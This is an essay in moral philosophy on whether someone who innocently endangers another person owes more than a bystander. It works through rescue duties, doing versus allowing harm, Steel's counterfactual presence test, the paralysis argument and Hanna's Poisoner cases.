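# What Innocent Creators of Threats Owe to Those They Endanger

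## The innocent creator of a threat and the bystander

An innocent creator of a threat is someone who endangers another person through no fault of their own. Examples include a driver whose well-kept car suddenly swerves towards a pedestrian and a person who passes on an infection before feeling any symptoms. Such people are discussed in philosophical work on rescue and self-defence and in the theory of tort law, which deals with injuries between private parties. A common view is that they owe the person in danger more than a bystander does, where a bystander is someone who could help but had no part in causing the danger. This view is hard to defend because the innocent creator did nothing that a careful person would have avoided.

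Ana is hiking along a hillside with ordinary care. She steps on a rock that has always held, but this time it rolls to the bottom and pins Ben by the leg in a stream. The stream is rising and will soon cover his head. Ana can climb down and lever the rock off him. So can Cai, another hiker, who is just as near and just as strong but had nothing to do with the rock. Must Ana do more for Ben than Cai must, and if so, why?

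If only Ana or only Cai is there, and the rescue would mean nothing worse than wet boots, that person has to help. Any difference between their duties would show in other cases. When both are present and either could rescue Ben alone, perhaps Ana should be the one to climb down. Perhaps she must go even if moving the rock would break her wrist, though Cai could refuse if it would break his. Ben or a third party might be entitled to force Ana to help where they could not force Cai. The two might also differ in whether they have to pay for Ben's leg.

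### What Cai owes

Cai's duty is the duty of easy rescue. In the philosopher Peter Singer's classic 1972 example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and can pull the child out, but will get muddy clothes. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must do it. The political theorist David Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, treats this as a duty of justice. The child has a right to be rescued, and other people may use reasonable force to make a reluctant rescuer act. For example, someone on a beach who cannot swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea unless the swimmer goes in after a drowning bather.

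Writers disagree about how easy an easy rescue has to be. Singer holds that we must prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and a broken wrist is not comparable to a life. T. M. Scanlon asks for a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Miller says that the sacrifice must be significantly less than the harm to the victim, and declines to fix an upper limit. Sandy Steel's *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk* (2025) is stricter, limiting the duty to small sacrifices and to imminent danger to a person's life or fundamental interests. The disagreement also affects how much more Ana might owe than Cai. If he must accept a broken wrist, there is little left for her to owe beyond that, but if he need only get his boots wet, she might owe much more.

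Miller also has to explain why the duty falls on whoever is nearby, when so many people could help so many strangers. He argues that someone in sudden danger usually depends on the person near enough to notice and act in time. The two also meet face to face, and it would be appalling to recognise another human being in desperate need and then walk away. Miller adds that we claim a kind of control over the space around our bodies and should accept some responsibility for what happens there. These reasons apply equally to Ana and Cai.

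In Miller's view, when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty first falls on them together. They must divide it fairly, by drawing straws if need be, and a fair division can allow for the fact that one of them swims better or is terrified of water. Each must then do their share as a matter of justice. If one defaults, the others have a strong reason to take over, and often a humanitarian duty, but in general nobody may enforce that further duty. This account doesn't single out Ana. If the duty of rescue were the only consideration, she and Cai could draw straws, and if Cai lost, she could leave the rescue to him.

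Miller does describe one person whose position differs from that of the other potential rescuers. A lifeguard is finishing his lunch while a bather struggles, and another person on the beach goes in instead. That person could rightly have forced the lifeguard to go, and can demand compensation from him for any costs of the rescue. The lifeguard has no such claims in return. He agreed to his post, and much of the dispute about innocent creators is over whether setting the rock in motion can put Ana in a similar position although she agreed to nothing.

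Many people would say that it can, because people should clean up their own messes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* develops this idea by noting that I cannot make a mess on my land and send you the bill for clearing it, or move the mess onto your land and leave it there. My responsibility for the mess also doesn't seem to depend on how hard I tried to avoid making it. But a mess on my own land is plainly mine, whereas people disagree about whether the rock in the stream is Ana's mess or a piece of bad luck that happened to involve her boot.

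Refusing to help may change what Cai owes. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Sally could easily pull Jimmy out of a river but refuses, to keep her shoes dry. Jimmy can save himself only by knocking her into the water, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Even if she did not have to give up a finger for him at the outset, some writers argue that her refusal made her responsible for his predicament, so he may now impose the larger loss on her. Adil Haque holds that she need bear no greater loss than the original rescue would have involved. A fair comparison of Ana with Cai therefore has to start before either has refused anything.

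### Doing harm and allowing harm

Ana brought about Ben's danger and Cai did not. Philosophers distinguish doing harm (bringing a harm about) from allowing harm (failing to prevent it). Pushing a boulder down a hill onto someone is doing harm, while watching a stranger drown is allowing it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot proposed a finer division, which Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A person may initiate a harmful sequence of events, sustain one that would otherwise have stopped, enable one by removing a barrier, or forbear to prevent one. Foot counts the first two as doing harm and the last two as allowing it. On the face of it, Ana initiated a sequence, while Cai, if he walks on, forbears to prevent one.

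Saying that Ana did harm does not imply that she was at fault. A driver can kill a pedestrian without noticing, without intending to, and while driving carefully.

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot and Warren Quinn explain this by rights: we have strong rights against interference and weaker rights to aid. Quinn argues that without this priority, others could injure or kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, and his body would hardly be his own. James Rachels rejected this view with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same to his cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two men. Quinn can accept that verdict, since an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally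 bad even though killing is much harder to justify.

Even if Foot and Quinn are right, their view bears on whether Ana may step on the rock, and she has already done so. At the water's edge she has the same options as Cai, to help Ben or to leave him there, and leaving him looks like allowing harm. But if she leaves him and he dies, her own earlier act will have killed him. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm, and they disagree about how serious it is.

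### The facts and the evidence

Derek Parfit would say that whether it was wrong of Ana to step on the rock depends on the sense of "wrong." *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. In the magazine's example, a person snatches a baby's candy for fun and throws it in the dirt, not knowing that it is poisoned. This is a nasty thing to do on the evidence, but it saves the baby's life. A kinder person who leaves the baby to enjoy the candy does nothing wrong on the evidence, but the result is terrible.

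Ana is like the kinder person. Her step was permissible on the evidence, because the rock had always held, but impermissible on the facts, because this time it would crush a man's leg and leave him to drown. In Steel's parallel case, a farmer takes every reasonable precaution but treats crops with a chemical that turns out to be toxic and to reach land several miles away. If people had known, they could permissibly have stopped the farmer, just as Cai could have pulled Ana back by the arm if he had known about the rock.

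Fault is a failure to act as a reasonable and decent person would on the available evidence, so Ana is not at fault. Whether she wronged Ben is less clear. Steel distinguishes rights that depend on the facts from rights that depend partly on the evidence. On the view Steel discusses, property rights depend on the facts, so I violate your right if I use your property in the reasonable but mistaken belief that you agreed. Other rights, on this view, require only reasonable precautions. If Ben's right against accidental injury depends on the facts, Ana has wronged him, though innocently. If it requires only reasonable precautions, she has not wronged him, and any special duty she has must come from another source.

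### Four ways of harming without fault

People who harm others without fault are a mixed group. Steel separates four kinds of case:

- Harm permissible on the facts: someone damages another person's property to save her own life.
- Harm permissible on the evidence: someone injures a man whom he reasonably but mistakenly takes to be about to attack him.
- Excused harm: someone damages another person's leg because a third person will otherwise break both of his.
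- Harm without agency: someone has a heart attack, falls on another person and injures that person's leg.

The excused person acted impermissibly, and belongs on the list only because a decent person might have given in to such a threat.

Ana's step was permissible on the evidence, but she is not much like the man who mistakes a stranger for an attacker, because he means to hurt someone and she did not mean to affect anybody. She is more like the careful driver who loses control of a well-kept car, an example the philosopher Jeff McMahan made familiar. Philosophers call such a person a minimally responsible threat, meaning someone who endangers another through a careful, permissible act known to carry a small risk. It is debatable how far stepping on a rock that has always held carries a known risk.

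Small changes to the story would put Ana elsewhere on Steel's list. If she had knowingly sent the rock through Ben's empty tent to break a deadly fall, the damage would have been permissible on the facts. If a man with a gun had made her push the rock onto Ben, she would have an excuse. If she had fainted and fallen against it, she would have exercised no agency, and philosophers would call her a non-responsible threat. The standard example is a person whom the wind blows down a well towards someone at the bottom.

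These differences affect how each person can object to bearing the cost of the harm. Steel finds three possible complaints for someone who caused a harm: that she did nothing morality forbade, that she had no reasonable opportunity to avoid harming anyone, and that making her pay leaves her at the mercy of luck. The woman who wrecks someone's property to save her life can make the first complaint, but she can hardly say that the damage was unexpected. The man with the heart attack has as strong a case as anyone for the other two. Ana's position is in between, because she chose to go hiking but had no way of knowing about the rock. Whether complaints like hers defeat a claim for compensation is an old dispute. It concerns strict liability, a duty to bear the cost of a harm one caused despite taking reasonable precautions.

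### Averting, repairing, blaming and punishing

The rock has already injured Ben's leg, and the water threatens to drown him. A duty to avert requires stopping a threatened harm before it happens, and a duty to repair requires undoing or compensating for a harm after it has happened. Ana might have either duty without the other.

In *Defensive and Remedial Liability*, Steel doubts that the distinction between the two kinds of liability matters much. In one of Steel's cases, you have injected me with a poison, and I can reach the antidote only by breaking your arm. In the other, you are about to inject me, there is no antidote, and I can stop you only by breaking your arm. Steel finds it hard to see why my reasons for breaking it should differ. Steel also imagines a person who has wrongfully rolled two boulders down a hill. One has injured somebody, and the other is about to injure somebody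 else. If this person should die to save one of the two victims, Steel sees no reason to favour the one already injured.

But the poisoner and the boulder-roller are wrongdoers, and Steel is more hesitant about people who cause harm innocently. The 2025 article mentions in passing that an innocent creator has "the general duty to protect from future harm", without arguing for it, and later suggests that someone who innocently harms an innocent person perhaps has only a reason to compensate. On that view, Ana would have to get Ben out of the water, but whether she must pay for his leg would remain an open question.

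The dispute is about Ana's duties to avert and repair harm, and neither duty implies blame. Steel points out that being under a duty to compensate is a moral position, while blaming is something that people do or feel. Ana can owe Ben a great deal without deserving reproach, and punishing her for a careful step would be absurd. A duty is also different from a permission to enforce it. Suppose that a stranger generously lets you break her arm so that you can escape some serious harm. Steel observes that gratitude may require you to offer her compensation, yet nobody may force you to do so, because forced gratitude is worth little or nothing.

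### The order of the questions

Judging what Ana owes means taking several questions in turn, and a "no" to the opening one makes her a second bystander.

1. Did Ana create the threat to Ben, or was she only one of the conditions that let it happen?
2. If she created it, how bad would it be for her to leave him there? It might be as bad as killing him, no worse than failing to save a stranger, or something in between.
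3. What grounds her duty? One answer appeals to outcome responsibility, which is responsibility for the results of one's conduct whether or not one was at fault.
4. Do corrective justice, the part of justice that concerns putting right what one person has done to another, and fairness supply a better ground, and do they also require her to pay for the leg?
5. How much must she bear: a broken wrist, a lost hand, her life?
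6. May Ben, or Cai on his behalf, force her to bear it? This turns on liability to defensive harm, the condition of not being wronged when harmed in order to avert a threat.

We can check the answers against experiments on ordinary judgment. We can also consider an AI agent that sets off a harm while doing permitted work, to find out which of the questions still make sense when the creator of the threat is not a person.

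## Deciding whether someone created the threat

Ana clearly created the threat, because her boot set the rock rolling. But people contribute to dangers in many other ways, and it isn't always clear whether a contributor should be grouped with Ana or with Cai.

### Causal roles

The person blown down the well is a threat only because of her body's weight, and she can't help falling. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, the person who poses the threat could end it. An earthquake knocks you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you get up. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) find it implausible that you would merely be allowing her to die if you lay still.

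In *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, Christian Barry uses a cart on a hillside to distinguish several other roles. Dirk starts a threat by pushing a heavy cart down towards Vicky. Ella removes a rock that would have stopped a cart already rolling. Ollie does neither, but he is sitting where he blocks Vicky's escape. Alice is merely standing nearby.

A person can enable a threat from a human attacker, as Ella does with the cart. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Helen Frowe, Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison, and Andy shoots them at a victim. Annabel and Annika enable a threat that Andy poses.

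Innocent people can fill any of these roles. Dirk may have stumbled into the cart, Ollie may have stopped for lunch without knowing anyone would need the path, and Annabel may think she is supplying a sports club.

### Threats and bystanders

Barry is replying to Frowe's *Defensive Killing* (2014), which divides such people into direct threats, indirect threats and bystanders. A direct threat such as Dirk will have killed Vicky if she dies, with nobody else's decision in between. An indirect threat contributes in some other way. Ollie would not have killed Vicky but would have endangered her, and Barry agrees with Frowe that this makes him more than a bystander. A bystander makes no causal contribution, so Alice remains one even if she hopes the cart will hit Vicky. Frowe wants us to be able to tell threats from bystanders before we know who is innocent. The label matters because she expects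 a direct threat to bear more than an indirect one to avoid endangering somebody. Barry isn't sure where she would put Ella, who may have killed Vicky or may only have let the cart through.

Frowe also holds that a bystander cannot be responsible for the threat. In her example, Walker sees a child drowning in a lake, could easily save her, and strolls on. Frowe blames Walker for failing in a duty to rescue, but not for any contribution to the danger. Barry objects with the case of Abel, another man on the hillside, who notices a button that will raise a fence in front of Vicky. Abel knows what the button does but doesn't press it. Barry argues that Abel becomes responsible for the persistence of the threat, though he had no part in starting it.

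The argument depends on what counts as a cause. If a cause is anything the harm depended on, Abel's failure to press the button is a cause, just as a doctor's failure to treat a patient can cause a death. If a cause must have a physical connection to its effect, Abel is not a cause, but neither are Ella and Ollie, and Frowe already regards Ollie as a contributor. Barry adds that we hold people responsible for many things to which they have no physical connection. Someone who promised to feed a friend's dog and never turned up is responsible when it dies.

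Barry seems right about Abel, but refusing an easy rescue, as Sally refused Jimmy, isn't creating a threat. Barry himself distinguishes Abel from Dirk, Ella and Ollie. Vicky could say that she was doing fine before any of those three came along, but she couldn't say that about Abel.

### Imagining the person away

Vicky's complaint suggests a counterfactual test of whether the victim would have suffered this harm if the agent's body and resources had not been there. *Rationalising Omissions Liability in Negligence* (Steel 2019) develops the test for English tort law, which generally imposes no liability for a pure omission. Steel thinks that the distinction between acts and omissions is only a rule of thumb. Suppose I pay by direct debit towards a brain surgeon's operations. I carelessly misread a newspaper article as saying that the surgeon was negligent, and I tell my bank to stop the payments.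 A patient then dies whom the surgeon could have saved with the money. My careless act led to the death, but it hardly seems that I owed the patient the money.

To test whether I created a threat by imagining my absence, we have to decide what to remove and when. If we imagine that I had never existed, the test gives the right result for the cancelled payment, since the patient would have died anyway. But it gives the wrong result if I once saved your life and today carelessly run you over, because I have obviously injured you even though you are no worse off than if I had never existed. If we remove me only at the moment of the act, the test gets the car accident right but the payment wrong, because the bank would have gone on paying. Steel therefore removes both my body and my resources at the time of the careless act. The test then shows that I didn't create the threat to the patient,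 who would have died without my money, but did create the threat to you, since you would have been unhurt without my car.

A man on a dock could lift a drowning stranger out of the water. Instead, he throws her into the air to get a more dramatic video, and her head hits a pipe. She survives with a severe brain injury. She would have died without him, so he has not made her worse off overall. Steel therefore changes the test to ask whether she has suffered some particular damage that she would not have suffered in his absence, and the brain injury is such damage.

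On this test, Dirk, Ella and Ollie created the threat to Vicky, while Alice and Abel did not. Ana created the threat to Ben, and Cai did not. Steel would welcome the result for Ella. A fire brigade can be liable for turning off a sprinkler system, and Steel finds it arbitrary that an English judge in 1997 held that the coastguard owed no similar duty when it misdirected other rescuers.

The test sometimes wrongly implies that someone did not create a threat. Suppose two people carelessly fire at a third, and both bullets hit the victim's head at once. If either shooter had not fired, the victim would still have been shot in the head. Steel replies that each bullet will almost always damage some small part of the body that the other misses. That may be true of bullets, but suppose that Ana and another hiker had stepped on the rock at the same instant, and that the weight of either was enough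 to move it. The rock would have crushed the same leg if only one of them had stepped on it, so neither hiker caused any damage that would not have happened without her. Steel mentions a vaguer test, based on whether conduct of this kind typically makes such damage more likely. Both hikers would meet that test.

Steel also imagines a drowning man who climbs into a stranger's boat with a trapdoor in it. He would have drowned without the boat, so under the test the owner does not harm him by opening the trapdoor. Steel accepts that this can't be right and makes an exception for people in dire need who are already using someone else's property.

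The test also counts people as creators of a threat when they had almost nothing to do with the harm. Suppose Dora had stopped Ben at the start of the trail to ask the way, and the delay put him in the stream just as the rock came down. Without the delay he would have been safely past. Negligence law avoids this problem because the duty of care covers only harm that the defendant could reasonably foresee. But nobody could have foreseen Ana's accident either. Steel accepts that people can create dangers that were unforeseeable at the time, as when a manufacturer discovers a hidden defect in goods it has already sold and must then take care to protect its customers. So even if foreseeability affects a person's responsibility, something else has to distinguish Ana from Dora.

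### Causing a need and saving a life

Harry Silverstein devised the following case in 1987, and David Boonin took it up in *A Defense of Abortion* (2003). A doctor's patient is about to die of a rare disease. The doctor prescribes the only drug that will cure the patient, though it often makes the kidneys fail some years later. The patient's kidneys do eventually fail, and he will die unless he can use the doctor's kidneys for nine months, because nobody else has the right blood type. Must the doctor agree?

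Boonin thinks the doctor is responsible for the patient's being alive, but not for the fact that, given that he is alive, he needs help. The doctor had no way to keep him alive with healthy kidneys. Boonin uses this distinction to answer the argument that a woman who conceives after voluntary sex owes the fetus the use of her body because she caused it to depend on her. He replies that she may have caused the fetus to exist, but she never had the option of its existing without that need.

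Steel's test doesn't draw this distinction. Without the doctor and the drug, the patient would not have suffered kidney failure, because he would have been dead. The doctor has therefore caused a particular damage, just as the man on the dock did. The difference is that the man on the dock could have pulled the stranger out unhurt. So we should also ask whether the agent could have acted in a way that left this person both alive and free of the need. If the doctor had a second drug with no side effects and picked up the wrong bottle because the manufacturer had mislabelled it, he could have done so, and he is an innocent creator of the patient's need. Ana could have done so too, by putting her foot somewhere else.

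The doctor's case is weaker evidence against a special duty than it looks, because the demand is so large that it could keep us from noticing a small duty. Nine months attached to another person is a great deal to ask, and most people would let even a careless doctor hesitate. If the patient needed only a pint of blood, we might think that the doctor should be the one to give it.

### Other people's decisions

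People often contribute to harm that someone else carries out. In a pair of cases based on Kai Draper's work, Bad Guy threatens to kill Victim. In Gun 1, he will kill her unless she shoots an innocent person. In Gun 2, his gun is locked in a safe, and he will kill her unless she gives him the code, after which he will shoot an innocent person himself. Many people see a significant moral difference between the cases and think doing harm is harder to justify than enabling someone else to do it. Yet the presence test gives the same result in both cases if only Victim knows the code, because the innocent person would have been safe without her.

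This need not count against the test, because an enabler may still have created a danger even though enabling is easier to justify. Annika and Annabel seem morally on a par with Andy, although he does the shooting. Some writers reply that this is because the three are working together, and that an enabler outside a joint enterprise is in a better position. MacAskill and Mogensen offer a case without a joint enterprise. A brutal dictator wants to buy weapons from you to murder civilians, and will go to a competitor if you refuse. They think you should refuse because otherwise you would be an active party to the killing. They also quote Foot, who wrote that having someone killed "seems just the same morally speaking" as killing him.

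All these people know what they are helping with. The case is harder if Annabel believes her arrows are going to a sports club and then learns the truth. She probably has more reason than a passing stranger to warn the victim, but the victim's complaint is against Andy, and he is the one who should stop.

### Small shares

Bad Guy is holding his victim down in a bathtub and offers $20 to anyone who will help. Then 110 people each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. The victim would still drown if any one helper were absent, so by the presence test no helper created the threat. Yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill a helper if that is the only way to escape. For cases like this, Derek Parfit says I should also ask whether my act is one of a set of acts that will together harm people.

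It is hard to say to what degree each helper is a cause. A helper might be a hundredth of the cause, or a hundred-and-tenth, or none of it, since the victim would have drowned even without that helper's litre. Several writers argue roughly that civilians who contribute to an unjust war are causes only to a small degree, and conclude that they are not liable to be killed for it. Carolina Sartorio doubts that causal contributions come in degrees at all. Victor Tadros and others doubt that a measure of them would matter morally as much as people want it to. Other philosophers are still trying to construct such a measure.

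Most people contribute to harm in small ways through ordinary activities. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, lists driving, flying, buying clothes made in sweatshops and owning a phone containing coltan whose sale may help fund war in the Congo. No one person's actions cause the damage alone. Lichtenberg thinks that having harmed someone, even by accident, always provides an extra reason to help, but that this reason may not add much if the reasons to help a stranger are already strong.

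Lichtenberg suggests that each person's duty might be to do a fair share. An American, for instance, might cut his carbon emissions to a level that would be sustainable if everyone in the country did the same. This is a sensible limit on what he must give up, but it doesn't identify anyone he has endangered in the way Ana has endangered Ben. She also points out that we cannot say how people would have fared without events as long and complicated as colonialism, so the presence test gives no answer in such cases.

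### The paralysis argument

Lichtenberg's consumers can at least find out what kind of harm they are contributing to. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss harms that nobody can trace. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is conceived. Everything that child does, including its effects on later births, follows from your trip. Eventually some of these people will cause fatal car crashes that would not otherwise have happened. Your trip will also prevent other fatal crashes in the same way. The deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each number in the thousands or even the millions.

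Many people would let the harms and benefits of your trip cancel out. Non-consequentialists, who think that morality depends on more than outcomes, usually can't, because they hold that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. MacAskill and Mogensen compare your trip to rolling magic dice for a dollar, where a roll below the average saves a life and any other roll kills someone. On these views, you ought not to roll.

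Suppose that a distant harm and an equally large distant benefit each have probability *p*, whether you act or sit still. Let *h* be the strength of your reason against doing the harm, *a* the strength of your reason against allowing it, and *b* the strength of your reason in favour of the benefit, which MacAskill and Mogensen take to be the same whether you bring it about or let it happen. The expected balance of reasons is then *p*(*b* − *h*) if you act and *p*(*b* − *a*) if you sit still. Since *h* is greater than *a*, sitting still is better by *p*(*h* − *a*). Each such difference is tiny, but there are so many distant effects that together the differences outweigh your reason to buy milk, and the argument implies that you should do as little as possible.

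MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and see it as a problem for the non-consequentialist. They aren't certain that it requires you to sit still, because of cases like Bennett's earthquake, but they expect any alternative to be almost as unattractive. The best way out they can find is to devote your life to improving the very long-term future. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that they never establish that *h* is large enough for the harms to outweigh the benefits. If it were, having children would be wrong too, and few non-consequentialists believe that. The post also rejects the proposed way out, because anyone who makes a long human future more likely brings about still more harm.

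The facts about traffic and conception are a problem for the idea of an innocent creator, whether or not non-consequentialism is defensible. If your trip to the supermarket created every danger that would not have existed without it, then you and Cai have both innocently endangered countless strangers.

### Limits on remote effects

The philosopher James Lenman thinks we can ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no fixed probability could serve as the threshold for disregarding an effect. Suppose you may press a button for some small benefit because its chance of killing one person is just below the threshold. You then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people. Surely you have to reconsider. A threshold that moved with the stakes would be more plausible, but they already weigh probabilities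 against stakes in their argument. In any case, a limit of this kind would exempt Ana as well as the shopper.

A more causal approach examines the chain between the act and the harm. On Fiona Woollard's account, an agent does harm only if the facts linking the act to the harm are substantial, which roughly means that they concern what is the case rather than what is not. A chain that runs through centuries of births and car journeys is likely to include a fact that isn't substantial. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of a stage illusionist's box that contains a machine with millions of parts. Nobody knows how the machine works, but if you press the button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. You will have killed that person, whatever happened inside the box. In the comments on his blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that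 the example is also a problem for the view that an agent's share in a harm shrinks with each step.

Even a fair bet can create a threat. The trip was as likely to help any given person as to harm them, so perhaps nobody could reasonably object to it in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen challenge this reasoning with an ambulance whose computer will not let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths on board. Everyone in the town may be safer for having the ambulance, but it still seems wrong to use it. Even if they are mistaken about the ambulance, a fair bet at most makes the trip permissible, and a permissible act can still create a threat, as Ana's step did when it set the rock rolling.

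Remote victims might also owe their existence to the act that leads to their injury, so it is hard to say that the act made them worse off. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before this was true of everyone affected. Chappell reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the special rules against harming cover only harm that we intend or use as a means. Chappell notes that most non-consequentialists want the rules to cover more, since they would also forbid driving over one person on the way to rescue five. This limit would also exempt Ana, who intended no harm.

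The most useful proposal is in a reader's comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post. The commenter distinguishes a weak sense of "cause", in which every event causes whatever comes later, from a sense in which a cause makes a certain kind of event more likely. In the second sense, carbon emissions caused recent floods in Lisbon because they made such extreme weather more likely. A woman's schoolteacher did not cause the birth of the woman's child, although the child would not exist if the teacher had kept the class in for another minute. On this view, the shopper did not create the distant car crashes, because driving to the supermarket makes fatal crashes a century from now no more likely than staying at home does. Pressing the illusionist's button does make a death more likely, so the mysterious box is no objection to this view.

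The proposal also separates Ana from Dora, because stepping on a rock on a hillside makes it a little more likely that the rock will roll onto somebody, while stopping a hiker to ask the way doesn't. But the answer depends on how we describe the act. Given exactly how the rock was lying and where Ana was about to step, stopping Ben for forty seconds at that moment made the accident certain. A defender has to say which description counts. The obvious choice is the one that a sensible person at the start of the trail could have given, but then the test depends after all on what people could have known.

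## Judging a failure to undo one's own earlier act

If Ana leaves Ben in the stream and he drowns, she will have let herself do harm, whereas Cai would only have let a stranger die. If letting oneself do harm is worse, Ana may owe Ben more than Cai does.

In *Två handling/underlåtelse-paradoxer* ("Two act/omission paradoxes", 2002), Ingmar Persson used cases of failing to undo one's own earlier act to attack the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. He returned to them in *From Morality to the End of Reason* (2013). Suppose you have pushed Vic, and he will fall into an abyss unless you now help him. If letting Vic die is sometimes permissible when killing him would be wrong, there must be circumstances in which you may let him fall. But then you would be letting yourself kill him, which must be wrong if killing him is wrong. So the same failure to help seems both permissible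 and wrong.

Fiona Woollard, reviewing the book, calls this way of putting the objection unfortunate. Defenders of the distinction usually contrast killing with *merely* letting die, which they don't mean to include cases where the agent caused the danger. McMahan, for example, counts an omission as letting someone die only if the agent didn't cause the need for help. This removes the contradiction but leaves open how wrong it is to let Vic fall.

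### Poisoner

Jason Hanna took up that question in 2015 with a case called Poisoner. This morning a woman put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him now. She could instead save two strangers drowning in a pond, but she doesn't have time to do both. Hanna's intuition is that she must warn her own victim. A passer-by with the same choice should presumably save the two strangers.

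Now suppose two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger stuck on the road. Hanna's intuition is that she must not do it, even though the two will die of her poison.

In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh explains why these verdicts seem to conflict. The pond verdict makes sense if failing to warn the man is like killing him, because nobody may kill one person to save two others. If it were merely allowing harm, the poisoner would be choosing between letting one person die and letting two die, and she should save the two. The road verdict makes sense if letting her victims drink is like allowing harm. If it were like killing them, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing two, much like Philippa Foot's trolley driver, who must run over either one person or five. Foot thought that the driver may steer towards the one,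 but the poisoner may not kill one person to save her two victims.

Both verdicts can be true if letting oneself do harm falls between doing harm and merely allowing it. Let *h* be the strength of the reason against killing someone now, *a* the strength of the reason to save a stranger, and *v* the strength of the reason to save one's own victim. If the strengths of reasons add, the pond verdict requires *v* > 2*a* and the road verdict requires *h* > 2*v*, so *h* must be more than 4*a*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's versions, with five people in the pond and five about to drink the tea, *v* must be more than 5*a* and *h* more than 25*a*.

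It is hard to explain why *v* should fall between *a* and *h*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Hanna argues that any promising reason to think *v* greater than *a* also seems to make it equal to *h*, and that any promising reason to think it less than *h* also seems to make it equal to *a*. Unruh considers putting such cases in a third category, "dallowing", but thinks that this would only name the problem. We would still have to say how much worse dallowing is than allowing, and why.

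The examples are contrived, but Unruh thinks institutions are often in the poisoner's position. Suppose a city council bought cheap switchboards for its railway years ago, and they turn out to be faulty. If it doesn't replace them, it lets itself do harm. A campaign group that could have put pressure on the council but didn't merely allows harm. A government that paid for coal-fired power stations could let itself do harm fifty years later by failing to act on climate change, even if everyone in office had been replaced.

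### A killing that lasts all day

We might explain the pond verdict by saying that the poisoner's killing isn't over yet. It began when she put the poison in the pot and will end when the man drinks, so her failure to warn him is part of it. But then we need a further reason why she may not drive over the stranger to prevent two killings she has already begun.

The reason might be that what we do now matters more than what we did earlier. Persson calls this idea the present-self focus and finds it mysterious. Woollard replies that we have a special relationship to our present actions because they reflect what we are now deciding. The poisoner is now deciding whether to drive over the stranger, but she can only limit the effects of the poisoning, which she decided on this morning.

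This reply doesn't help when the agent has already begun both killings, as in another of Hanna's cases, Two Buttons. Last week a woman started something that is now about to kill five people. Five minutes ago she learned that pressing button 1 would save them but kill one other person, and she pressed it. If she now presses button 2, she will cancel button 1's effects, so the one will live and the five will die.

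Pressing button 1 was wrong for the same reason that driving over the stranger would be. Hanna thinks defenders of the doing/allowing distinction would therefore tell the agent to press button 2. It would be odd to forbid her to start the reaction but permit her to let it run when she could easily stop it. Unruh isn't sure, because the five are no longer under threat and pressing button 2 would endanger them again.

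Hanna suggests that our intuitions depend on how close to the present the harmful act is. The woman pressed button 1 only five minutes ago, so she should stop that killing first. Unruh tests this with a case in which the woman chooses before either act. She knows that she will endanger the five and later press button 1, and she can now disable the button. Endangering the five is the nearer act, so Hanna's suggestion implies that she should prevent that killing by leaving button 1 working. But it seems permissible to disable the button, because pressing it would be wrong. Unruh concludes that our intuitions follow the order of the acts, and doubts that the importance of present choices can explain why the order should matter.

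The order may not matter either. Suppose the woman accidentally poisoned one teapot on Monday and another on Tuesday, and has time to empty only one. It would be strange to say that she must save Tuesday's drinker because she poisoned that pot later. Unlike Tuesday's drinker, the person threatened by button 1 can complain that the woman endangered him to rescue the five.

### Allowing harm that one began

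Unruh prefers to say that the poisoner allows harm if she keeps quiet, but in a worse way than the passer-by does. Letting someone die is also worse if he is your friend or you have promised to save him, and less bad if saving him would be very difficult. But the pond verdict doesn't depend on facts like these. It seems right even if the man is a stranger to the poisoner and someone pressured her into poisoning the tea. She differs from the passer-by because she has already done something that will become a killing if she keeps quiet.

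This easily explains the road verdict, because nobody may kill one person to avoid allowing two deaths. It also applies to Two Buttons. The woman started both threats, so her responsibility for her own acts counts equally on each side. If the five aren't yet safe, she is choosing between letting herself kill one person and letting herself kill five, and she should leave button 2 alone. If they are already safe, pressing it would be a new killing of five people, which is even worse.

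*Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh 2020) reverses the numbers, which makes the result less clear. Suppose the woman endangered one person last week and has saved him by starting a reaction that will kill five. She should undo the rescue if that counts as letting him die, but perhaps she may not if it counts as killing him. On McMahan's view, someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needs more from her or hasn't yet begun to work. So the answer depends on how far the rescue has progressed. Unruh points out that a strict rule against recreating threats would protect the one person and let the five die.

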